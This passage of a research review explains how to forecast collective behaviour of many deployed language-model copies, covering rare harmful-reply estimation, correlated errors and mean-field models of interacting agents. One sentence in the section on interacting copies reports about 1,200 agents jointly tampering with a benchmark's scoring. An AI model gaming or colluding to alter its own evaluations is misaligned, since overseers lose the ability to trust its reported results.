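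Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. They had another model reword each harmful question 25 times, with no attempt at trickery. For Phi-4, a small open-weight model, one rewording of a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes raised the chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to about one in five. That was the most harmful of the 25 versions, so it isn't typical. But it means a "kind of context" may have to be as narrow as a particular phrasing, and a forecaster would need to know how many people use each phrasing. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise found that its estimates depended strongly on the assumed collection of prompts.

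### Reading a rate from the weights

All of these methods run the model. The Alignment Research Center, which wrote the original ELK report, wants to estimate what a network does by analysing its weights instead. A developer already has the weights, so this analysis would give it knowledge of the policy that doesn't depend on which prompts it tried.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. It would happen on average once in 10¹⁸ runs, too rarely to observe by sampling. Someone who understood the network well enough to identify the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

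Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did something like this for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. It starts with a statistical summary of the possible inputs, which includes their averages, how they vary together, and finer details of their distribution. It then calculates how each layer in turn changes this summary. The summary after the last layer contains the average output.

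On networks with four hidden layers, the method's squared error was sometimes less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computation. It did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that many samples could detect, with an error under 30%. It did worse on deeper networks, and its most detailed version did worse than sampling at eight layers.

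These networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a bell curve that the researchers had specified exactly. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem, along with inputs whose distribution is known only through samples. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes training frontier models with such estimates as a long way off.

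The restriction on inputs matters as much here as the restriction on weights. Reading a language model's weights perfectly would reveal *p(c)* for any context, however rare, but calculating a total would still require *f(c)* and *N*.

### When every copy gets the same surprise

An expected count is an average over many possible months, and the count in any one month can differ from it a lot. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. The variance is the square of the standard deviation.

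A single copy that acts with chance *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). If *N* copies act independently, their variances simply add up. If the actions of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs contributes an extra *ρp*(1 − *p*), so that

variance of the count = *Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

With 10,000 copies and *p* = 0.01, the expected count is 100. If the copies are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, and nearly every month has between 70 and 130 cases. A correlation of just 0.01 between copies raises the standard deviation to about 100.

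Copies that never interact can still be correlated, because something can affect all of them at once. Suppose that on a random half of days, something in the news gives every conversation a 2% chance of the action, and on other days the chance is zero. The average rate is 1%, so the expected count among 10,000 copies is 100. But that count almost never occurs, because half of the days have about 200 cases and the rest have none. The correlation between any two copies is about 0.01.

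Within any one day, these copies are independent. A forecaster who knew what sort of day it was could use the ordinary formula and be right to within about 14 cases. The copies are correlated only for a forecaster who doesn't know this, such as a copy with no access to the news. Adding copies doesn't help that forecaster, as the table shows for *p* = 0.01.

| Number of copies | Expected count | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if *ρ* = 0.01 |
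|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,950 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 315 | 99,500 |

When copies act independently, the spread of their total becomes tiny relative to the total as more copies are added, which is why one might expect large deployments to be predictable. If a shock affects all the copies, the spread stays about as large as the total. At 10 million copies, even a correlation of one in ten million between copies doubles the variance of the total, and that correlation is too small for any experiment on pairs of copies to detect.

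The shock can also be in the policy, such as an undiscovered flaw. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat a model shared by many financial agents as a common exposure to such shocks. In their mathematical model, adding agents can't reduce the expected loss in the worst cases below a certain floor. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) finds the same limit in learning. When many agents built on one model extract information from a source, the shared part of their error limits what they can learn together, however many agents there are.

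Real deployments show some sign of such shocks. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than it changed between that model and the next. They caution that OpenAI was updating its system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) during these periods, which makes it harder to compare models. For forecasting a total, though, a new system prompt is a good example of a shared shock, because it reaches many copies at once.

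### How alike the answers are

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the randomness of individual copies from the errors they share. It had small models estimate quantities that are hard to look up and call for a rough calculation. On four data sets, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of between 0.73 and 0.91 across questions. Once the question was fixed, the remaining correlation was close to zero. The copies' answers varied independently, as the formula assumes, but around a shared error on each question.

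Because of that bias, combining the answers of 30 agents typically reduced the error of a single agent by only about 1% to 2%. Thirty independent answers without a shared bias would have reduced it by 57% to 85%.

Agents that carry out longer tasks also tend to fail together. In a control pair from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), the two agents could not communicate, yet the odds that one failed were about 160 times as high when the other had failed. Many such results probably arise because some tasks are hard for all copies. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested this with copies that had to work out what a teammate in the card game Hanabi knew. A statistical model that included only the difficulty of each case and the accuracy of each language model predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if the copies erred independently.

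If half of the savers used another company's model, the correlation would fall, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

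A single average correlation can also understate how bad the worst cases are. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that all of them failed together on 16 of 480 questions in one set and on 6 of 200 in a harder one. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted far fewer. The variance formula also uses only the correlation between pairs, so it gives the right standard deviation but doesn't determine how often nearly every copy goes wrong at once.

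Researchers disagree about how much of this sameness is surprising. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out that the earlier paper compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and any two sensible answers to the same prompt will look alike by that standard. They still found some excess similarity under a stricter comparison, and changing the prompt made answers more varied. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

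Human choices are another possible baseline. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models with no incentive to agree or disagree made much more uniform choices than people did.

The baseline for forecasting a total depends on what the forecaster knows. If the forecaster knows which questions the copies will get, *p(c)* already reflects how hard each question is, so the forecast accounts for the copies' shared difficulty. Otherwise, that difficulty shows up as correlation between the copies and widens the spread of possible totals. The effect on the total is the same whether the copies agree because they share a flaw or because they all got the same prompt.

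### Harm that depends on the total

So far, each case has done the same amount of harm regardless of how many others there were. If one bad reply does $100 of damage, 110 do $11,000, and the expected harm can be calculated from the expected count alone. But many harms don't add up this way. A market can absorb some selling, a river can dilute some waste, and a hospital can cope with some extra patients, but past a certain point the harm rises steeply.

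Suppose a service breaks down if it receives 150 or more cases in a day. With 10,000 independent copies and an average of 100 cases a day, it will break down on fewer than one day in 500,000. With the shared shock from the news, it will break down on about half of all days. The expected count is 100 in both situations, so a forecast of the expected count alone doesn't distinguish a safe deployment from one that fails about half the time.

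The copies behind such a breakdown may all have behaved well, as with the savers, whose sales are each too small to move prices noticeably. But a single sale can still carry risk. Suppose a sell-off does $1 billion of harm once it passes some threshold, and every total from zero to ten million sales is equally likely. The chance that one particular sale pushes the total past the threshold is then about one in ten million, so its expected harm is about $100. If the total is almost certain to stay far below the threshold, the sale's expected harm is practically zero. To weigh even its own small contribution, a copy would therefore need to know how likely different totals are.

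Some collective harms don't show up in a total. Kim and colleagues used real résumés to simulate a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms choose at random, about 0.3% of applicants get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm picked one of a range of language models to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model that always gave the same ranking, the figure would be 75%. The total number of rejections is the same in all three cases, but the more alike the firms' rankings are, the more often the rejections fall on the same people.

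Part of that 20% would occur with careful human recruiters too, since some applicants suit a job less well than others. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using a single algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out entirely, and think critics have exaggerated the problem in general. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which applicants do better on average under a single algorithm, because about the same number of people get hired and those who receive offers have more firms to choose from.

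## Predicting interacting copies from one copy's responses

Predicting each copy's response separately and adding up the results works only while no copy's output affects another copy's input. In the savers' case, the first million sales might push share prices down, and the next savers would then ask for advice in a falling market. The chance that a copy recommends selling would depend on what earlier copies had recommended.

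Copies can also affect each other directly. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint et al., 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and jointly tampered with the scoring of the benchmark they were working on.

Researchers have nevertheless predicted how some groups of interacting copies behave from measurements of a single copy. They first measure the model's *response function*, which is the probability that one copy takes an action, given the information in its prompt about what others have done. They then simulate the group by drawing each copy's actions at random from that function, which takes almost no compute compared with running the model. For a large group, they can often solve an equation instead.

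### A forecast from four numbers

Suppose copies of a model keep choosing between two file formats, A and B. In each round, every copy sees the most recent choices of three other copies picked at random. Zero, one, two or three of those copies may have chosen A. A tester puts one copy in each of these four situations many times and records how often it chooses A.

| How many of the three chose A | Chance of seeing this if half of all copies use A | Measured chance that the copy chooses A |
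|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 90% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 100% |

If half of the copies use A now, multiplying the two percentages in each row and adding the results gives 57.5% of copies using A in the next round. Repeating the calculation from 57.5% gives 66%, then 76%, then 85%, and eventually every copy uses A.

This is a *mean-field approximation*, a calculation that replaces each copy's particular partners with the average state of the population. It works well for a very large group that mixes at random. In a group of ten, a few chance choices early on could lead every copy to B. Unlike the equation, a simulation would show how often that happens.

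A copy of this model might have no preference between A and B when it knows nothing about the other copies. A wins because copies follow a two-to-one majority for A 90% of the time but a two-to-one majority for B only 70% of the time.

### The naming game

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the naming game, which has far more than four situations. In this game, a group has to settle on a word with nobody in charge. In each round, two randomly chosen copies each name one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both copies gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each copy then sees its partner's word. A copy remembers only the last five rounds it played.

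Each copy gets a prompt that describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and lists the remembered rounds, and it must say what Player 1 should choose. The prompt never mentions a group, so when a word spreads through a thousand copies, none of them is aware that there are a thousand.

Each remembered round has four possible results, because the copy and its partner each said one of two words. A copy that remembers *h* rounds can therefore be in any of 4^*h* states. Counting every memory length from zero to five gives

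1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states

A language model chooses its next word by giving every candidate a score and converting the scores into probabilities. Flint and colleagues made the models answer in a fixed format with the chosen word first, so that they could read the two words' scores directly. If the scores are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the temperature is *T*, the chance of the first word is

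*q* = e^(*w*₁/*T*) / (e^(*w*₁/*T*) + e^(*w*₂/*T*))

Doing this for all 1,365 states gives a table of the model's entire policy for the game. A simulated copy looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word with the listed probability. The researchers built such tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model), each with eleven pairs of words, such as "he" and "she", from a benchmark of social stereotypes.

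The simulations are useful only if the tables match what the models do. In the preprint of their paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked 64 entries in one of Phi-4's tables, each against 1,000 written answers. Four differed significantly at the 5% level, and about three would be expected to by chance. They also had live models play whole games, which ended much as the simulations predicted. These games covered three of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, with 20 or 50 games at each group size, so the comparison could have missed differences of several percentage points.

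### The rate equation, term by term

A simulation follows every copy. For very large groups, Flint and colleagues instead follow the share of copies in each memory state. If *x*ₖ is the share in state *k*, then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The left side is the speed at which that share changes. Time runs in units in which each copy plays one round on average.

The term −*x*ₖ accounts for copies leaving state *k*. Playing a round rewrites a copy's memory, so copies leave at a rate per unit of time equal to the share of copies in that state.

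The double sum counts arrivals. The product *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ is the chance that a randomly chosen copy is in state *i* and its partner is in state *j*. *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that the copy's memory is in state *k* after they play. Adding up all the combinations of *i* and *j* gives the total flow into state *k*. (Sometimes a new round leaves the memory exactly as it was. The copy then counts as both a departure and an arrival, and the two cancel.)

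The policy enters through *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*). If the table gives the copy a chance *q*ᵢ of saying the first word and its partner a chance *q*ⱼ, there are four possible results:

| Copy says | Partner says | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First word | First word | *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ |
| First word | Second word | *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ⱼ) |
| Second word | First word | (1 − *q*ᵢ)*q*ⱼ |
| Second word | Second word | (1 − *q*ᵢ)(1 − *q*ⱼ) |

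Each result determines the copy's new state by adding one round to its memory and, if the memory is full, removing the oldest. Each of the 1,365 states has one equation, and a computer can step all the equations forward, starting with every memory empty.

The group has settled when the shares stop changing. This happens if all the copies remember only the first word, or only the second, provided that the policy then always repeats that word. Flint and colleagues calculated whether a small disturbance to such a consensus would grow or die away. The winning word's consensus was stable in most cases. The losing word's consensus was sometimes stable too, and then the winner depends on the starting shares.

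The equation also explains some failures to agree. For Llama with the words "less" and "more", neither consensus is stable, so a large group should stay mixed indefinitely, and large simulated groups did stay mixed.

### From a coin flip to a certainty

GPT-4o showed no preference between "White" and "African" when its memory was empty. Groups of GPT-4o copies still favoured "African", and larger groups settled on it more reliably.

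| Copies in the group | Chance that the group settles on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

In a small group, a couple of early matches can fill most of the copies' memories with one word, so luck strongly affects the outcome. In a large group, the luck averages out, and a slight bias in how copies respond to their memories pushes the group in the same direction round after round. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) calls this kind of luck *memetic drift* and finds that larger populations suppress it.

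If a thousand copies chose independently, with an even chance of saying either word, about 500 would say each. After interacting, all thousand say the same word, and a forecaster with the table can name it in advance. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain ranges from two copies (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ with "Black" and "White").

Interaction created a bias between "White" and "African" that a single copy didn't have. It amplified existing biases, such as the one between "American" and "Mexican", and reversed others. For example, a single copy of Llama prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay".

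Flint and colleagues compared these results with a standard mathematical model of the game, in which each player has a bias that its memories don't change. That model can only amplify a bias. A forecaster who knew only a language model's initial preference would likewise expect only amplification and miss every reversal.

The clearest example is the choice between "her" and "his". All four models had nearly the same initial tendency, but groups of QwQ or Phi-4 copies settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama copies settled on "his".

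A model's first preference is one of 1,365 entries, the one for an empty memory, and each copy uses it exactly once. Every later choice comes from the other 1,364, which describe, for example, what the copy does after two failures in a row or after its partner has switched words. Asking each of the four models which word it prefers would have given almost no clue that their groups would end up on opposite sides.

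Bias still grew with group size after changes to the payoffs, the memory length and the temperature. It also did so in a version where the copies gave each other short reasons for their choices, though the researchers haven't yet established whether reversals occur there too.

### When copies have fixed contacts

The rate equation assumes any copy can meet any other. Passaro and colleagues used the same tables to simulate groups of up to 100,000 copies, giving each copy a fixed set of contacts.

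Most of the predictions held up. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, the groups always agreed, and in 40 of those the same word won most runs on every kind of network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With free mixing, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 copies and in all runs with more. When every copy had just four contacts, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 copies and all runs with 100,000. So the same policy and number of copies can lead to opposite conventions, depending on which copies interact.

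Copies that keep meeting the same few partners remember many of the same rounds, so their memories are correlated. The product *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ in the rate equation assumes uncorrelated memories. A simulation can track the correlations, so the table still works as long as the forecaster knows the network. Knowing the network also helps predict timing, since agreement could take up to twelve times as long when copies had only four contacts.

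### Cascades and the number of contacts

In the naming game, a copy's memory contains everything that affects its choice. In other settings, it is easy to measure a copy's response while leaving out something that affects it. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied this with social media posts spreading among 1,000 agents, all running the small open-weight model Mistral 7B.

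A few randomly chosen agents start by sharing a post. Every other agent learns how many of the accounts it follows have shared the post, and answers yes or no to sharing it. An agent that declines is asked again whenever more of the accounts it follows share the post. The cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers. The researchers ran this with four political posts, on sparse and denser random networks and on a network with a few highly connected hubs.

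They also measured *f*(*m*, *k*), the chance that an agent shares a post when *m* of its *k* contacts have shared it. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of post, *m* and *k*, with *k* up to 155. This took about two million queries per post.

When the same proportion of their contacts had shared a post, agents with more contacts were more likely to share it. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share had a probability of at most 0.01 of sharing. With 20 of 100, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of them had, whereas one with 152 contacts reached that point at about 10%.

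To forecast a cascade, the researchers had to allow for agents being asked repeatedly. The chance that an agent has shared by the time *m* of its contacts have is

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

If an agent has a 10% chance of sharing after its first contact shares, 20% after the second and 30% after the third, the chance that it has shared by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

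The size of the cascade then follows from a mean-field equation. Let *s* be the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent who ends up sharing, and *ρ*₀ the fraction who shared at the start. Then

*s* = *ρ*₀ + (1 − *ρ*₀) × *A*(*s*)

Here *A*(*s*) is the average chance that an agent who didn't start the cascade ends up sharing, if each of its other contacts shares with probability *s*. The researchers calculate it by averaging *F* over the possible numbers of sharing contacts and over agents with different numbers of contacts. Because *s* appears on both sides of the equation, they start from *s* = 0 and recalculate *s* until it stops changing.

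Forecasts that used the full measured response closely matched the cascades among live agents, including the number of initial sharers a post needed to reach at least half of the network.

They then repeated the forecasts with a single response curve, averaged over all the numbers of contacts that occurred in the network. On the network with hubs, most agents have three to five contacts, and only 11% have ten or more. But the average gives each number of contacts equal weight, however few agents have it, so the curves for ten or more contacts make up 94% of the average. Agents with that many contacts share after a smaller proportion of their contacts have shared, so the averaged curve makes a typical agent much too willing to share. It predicts that a tiny number of initial sharers would lead the whole network to share. With live agents, about 6% to 15% of them had to share initially, depending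 on the post, for a cascade to reach at least half of the network.

A better choice of weights reduces this error but doesn't remove it, and a fixed correction wouldn't work because the error can be in either direction. Agents who saw one of their three contacts share a post about gun rights shared it 82% of the time, while the averaged curve predicted 45%. On the sparse network, where most agents have few contacts, the averaged curve therefore failed to predict a cascade that grew from 1.6% of agents to about 73%.

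Measuring the response in one big group and applying it to everybody also fails. In the earlier paper *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo (2024) measured how strongly models follow a majority when they can see the whole group, and found that this pull weakens as the group grows. Baumann and Starnini imitated such a measurement by giving every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. They predicted that the post would take off in every network from the smallest start when they applied this response to the proportion who had shared it, but would hardly spread when they applied it to the number who had.

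The full response's success is less surprising than it may sound, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. Their agents have no memory and see only the post, *m* and *k*. Replacing such an agent with a random draw at the same odds changes nothing, so the simulation has to match them apart from measurement error. The more informative finding is that the forecast fails badly when the measurement leaves out one thing the agents respond to.

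Even when the prediction used the full response, the live agents spread a post about defunding the police slightly earlier than predicted. Measurement error may be part of the reason, since small errors in *f* matter most near the point where a cascade takes off.

### Groups of different agents

Copies of one company's model may have different instructions, and they may also interact with copies of other companies' models. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 32 agents with different personas that debated maths problems or political statements for eight rounds. Some pairs of agents were friendly and others unfriendly.

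One study fitted a formula to how agents changed their minds in groups, rather than testing them in isolation. In the formula, an agent's chance of taking a side depends on its own leaning and on the opinions of its friendly and unfriendly contacts, which are weighted separately. On new questions, the formula predicted agents' later opinions from the starting opinions alone with 61% to 77% accuracy, on a measure that gives equal weight to agents who changed sides and agents who didn't. Assuming that nobody would change sides scored 53% to 65%. The formula did similarly well for a mixed group of 64 agents, half of them running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

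Rerunning the same group with the same question often led to a different kind of outcome, so nobody could have predicted each run reliably. The formula did better at predicting how often each kind of outcome occurred, with an average error of about three to five percentage points.

This is good evidence that mixed groups can be predictable, but the forecast needed data from groups that had already interacted. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that when different models play the naming game together, the group adopts the stronger model's word, because larger models stick more firmly to the majority in their memory. It does not establish whether this firmness can be measured before the models interact.

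Predicting individuals better doesn't always improve predictions of the group. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) compared the two kinds of prediction on 9,455 published records of agents' changing opinions. An agent's past opinions can help predict its next one when the true history is available. When forecasting the whole discussion, the simulation has to generate that history itself, and past opinions may then not help.

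### Outcomes that remain unidentified

Measuring how a copy responds to information doesn't reveal how often the information will reach it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, separate the two. For each route by which agents can influence one another, they estimate its reach, meaning how often it affects a decision at all, and the response when it does. In a group of *N* agents, the total effect is

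effect(*N*) = Σ reach(*N*) × response(*N*) + interactions between routes

where the sum covers all the routes.

In a simulation of gossip, simple rule-following agents told four others, chosen at random, whenever a partner behaved selfishly. As the group grew from 10 to 1,000 agents, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard gossip about its current partner fell from 75% to 1.3%. Agents still responded to gossip in the same way, but they so rarely heard any about their current partner that its effect on behaviour almost disappeared. When a public record replaced private gossip, the information stayed available in about 93% of decisions and the effect survived.

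With language models, too, reports of past refusals stopped reaching decisions in a larger group. In a game where agents could give a credit to a partner, a single report that the partner had previously refused to give was enough to make a Claude model refuse. Such reports led to ten refusals in a full group of eight agents, but in a group of 64 they didn't reach any of 945 decisions.

A model's response can depend on the prompt's wording. When the prompt gave only the number of people who had complained about a partner, Wu and Xiao found no sign that the size of the group mattered. When it also gave the percentage, group size did matter. With three complaints, a DeepSeek model never gave when the stated group size was 8, but gave 50% of the time at 40, 71% at 200 and 88% at 1,000. Before the test, Wu and Xiao had predicted 40% and 68% for the two middle sizes, with a margin of 20 points.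 They also predicted, wrongly, that Claude Sonnet 5 would ignore the stated size. It reacted once the percentage passed a threshold.

Wu and Xiao forecast a total only if they have found all the routes, know the response to each, and either know how the routes interact or have shown that they don't. Otherwise they call the total *unidentified* and predict only the separate routes. They declined to forecast one published experiment with language-model agents without separate measurements of how strongly the agents followed their neighbours and how biased they were on their own. The same rule is sensible for a model asked about its copies, since a confident total based on one known response could be badly wrong.

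They also report that, for another published system, they predicted the right kind of change but underestimated the group size at which it happens by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Measured responses can go out of date quickly. Over a few days, the rate at which one commercial model gave to a partner it knew nothing about rose from roughly 60% to 93%, although the model's name hadn't changed.

### What the measurement requires

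Flint and colleagues could measure a complete policy because their game is tiny. With three words instead of two, a five-round memory has 66,430 possible states, and with ten words it has about 10 billion. A ten-round memory with two words has about 1.4 million. Agents that write to each other freely have far too many possible contexts to list, so a forecaster has to guess which features of a message matter. That guess can be wrong, as it was with Baumann and Starnini's averaged curve.

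Reading probabilities from a single word also requires the model to answer before it reasons. If an agent reasons at length before acting, a tester would instead have to sample many complete answers in every state.

The two most successful studies used groups of identical agents, which suits a question about copies of one model better than it suits most questions about society. But copies may respond differently under each product's instructions, which could require a separate response function for each product.

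In all of these studies, researchers measured the policy and calculated the outcome. Nobody asked GPT-4o to estimate its own 1,365 probabilities, and the weak results for self-reported rates give little reason to think it could do so accurately. In the file-format example, an inaccurate self-report could change the predicted outcome. If the model reported that it follows a two-to-one majority for A 65% of the time, when the true figure is 90%, the same calculation would predict that every copy ends up using B.

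A model with access to fresh copies could run the measurements and the simulation itself, but it would still need to know how many copies there are, which ones interact and what messages they have already sent.

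## Why an accurate account of one copy can miss the group outcome

A forecaster can know exactly how a copy responds and still predict the wrong format, because the outcome also depends on how many copies use each format at the start. In the file-format example, a group that starts with half of its copies on A ends up using A everywhere. With the same four numbers, every copy ends up on B if fewer than one in eight start on A, because most copies then see no A users among the three they observe, and A's share shrinks each round until it disappears.

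Small mistakes about one copy can grow into large mistakes about the group, and copies can put each other in situations that nobody thought to test.

### Two outcomes from one policy

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the same policy can lead a group to either of two outcomes. Each group had 50 agents, all using the same model, and each agent supported one of two opposing positions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of every other agent's position and chose which position to support. Agents had no memory of earlier steps. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of positions, including a few trivial ones such as pizza and pasta.

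Call the positions A and B, and let *m* be A's lead, the share of agents on A minus the share on B. It runs from −1 to +1. For almost all models and pairs, one formula described the chance that an agent picks A:

*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1, so *P* rises from 0 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At *β* = 0, the agent picks at random. The number *h* is the agent's bias. An agent with *h* = 0.1 acts as if A's lead were 10 percentage points larger than it is.

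Take *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, which describes an agent that follows the majority fairly closely and slightly prefers A.

| Share of the group on A | Chance that the agent picks A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 35% | 31% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 45% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 100% | 99% |

A large group stops moving when the share already on A equals the chance that an agent picks A. Since A's share is (1 + *m*)/2, this happens when

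*m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]

With these values of *β* and *h*, the equation has three solutions, near +0.97, −0.20 and −0.93, which correspond to about 99%, 40% and 3% of the group on A. The middle one is a dividing point where no group stays for long. Each agent picks A half the time when 45% of the group is on A, so A's share grows, but only 31% of the time when 35% is on A, so its share shrinks. A large group that starts above 40% therefore ends up almost entirely on A, and one that starts below 40% almost entirely on B, even though every agent slightly prefers A.

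A strong enough bias removes the second outcome. As *h* increases, the solution at −0.93 and the dividing point move towards each other, and eventually they meet and vanish. Where they meet, the curve tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] just touches the straight line *m*, so the two have the same slope. The slope of the line is 1. The slope of the curve is *β*(1 − tanh²), which equals *β*(1 − *m*²) because tanh equals *m* at that point. Setting the slopes equal gives

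*m* = −√(1 − 1/*β*)

and putting this back into the first equation gives the boundary

*h* = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For *β* = 2, this comes to 0.71 − 0.44, or about 0.27. With a larger bias than that, the group always ends up on A. If *β* is 1 or less, agents follow the majority too weakly for two outcomes to exist at any bias.

At the boundary, an agent that sees an evenly split group picks A about 74% of the time. So a model could pick A in 70% of such trials, which looks like a clear preference, yet groups of its copies could still get stuck on B.

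De Marzo and colleagues found two stable outcomes for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. On one pair about gender, groups of Gemma agents that started evenly split always settled on the same side, but when 90% of the agents started on the other side, nearly all groups stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups ended up supporting renewable energy from every starting split.

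To test the boundary, the researchers picked 20 pairs at random for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavours. The groups mostly stayed on that side when the formula predicts two outcomes, and returned to the preferred side when it predicts one. A committed minority that joins such a group temporarily can also cause a shift that lasts after the minority leaves.

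These agents' only task was to name a position, and the researchers turned off or minimised reasoning in the models that offer it. Agents that think for longer, or that have a task with consequences, may follow the majority less. The S-shape held across five wordings of the prompt, but *β* and *h* changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary. The paper uses "collective misalignment" for any group that ends up opposite to where it would go from an even start, whether or not anyone is harmed.

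A copy questioned alone would say that it slightly prefers A. That answer would be honest and accurate whether the group was heading for A or B, but it would not include the group's initial state. The agents in this experiment could see the whole group's positions, but few copies in a real deployment can.

### How errors about one copy add up

Suppose the true bias is 0.1 but a forecaster measures it as 0.05. The forecaster then thinks that an agent facing an evenly split group picks A 55% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, and so estimates the dividing point at 45% instead of 40%. If a group starts with 42% on A, the forecaster predicts that A will almost disappear, when in fact nearly every agent will adopt it.

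*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, by Igor Itkin, uses a standard result from probability theory to limit how far such errors can carry:

error in the group forecast ≤ *R* × √(*D*/2)

The left side is the gap between the true average of some group quantity and its predicted average. *R* is the range of that quantity, which is 1 for the share of agents on A. *D* measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones over the whole run. If the copies in each round choose independently, given what they have seen, then

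*D* = *N* × *T* × *d*

where *N* is the number of copies, *T* the number of rounds, and *d* the average error per choice. (The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If choices within a round are correlated in a way that the forecast ignores, *D* gains a further term.)

If each copy's true chance of picking A is 60% and the forecast is 58%, the error per choice, *d*, is about 0.0008. For 32 copies over eight rounds, *D* is about 0.21, and the group forecast can be off by at most 32 percentage points. For 1,000 copies over the same number of rounds, the limit is 182 points, which doesn't rule out any error because a share can't be off by more than 100 points.

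That limit is a worst case. If the copies ignored each other, the forecast share would be off by only 2 points at any group size. But the formula shows why a good score on individual choices isn't enough to show that a forecast for a large group is reliable.

Reducing *d* lowers the limit on the error, but the actual error can still rise. Errors in the same direction add up across copies, while errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a forecast that is 10 points too high for half of the copies and 10 points too low for the rest gets the total right, while one that is 2 points too high for every copy gets it wrong. When copies interact, the group outcome may also depend on a few rare situations near a threshold, but an average score gives most weight to common situations.

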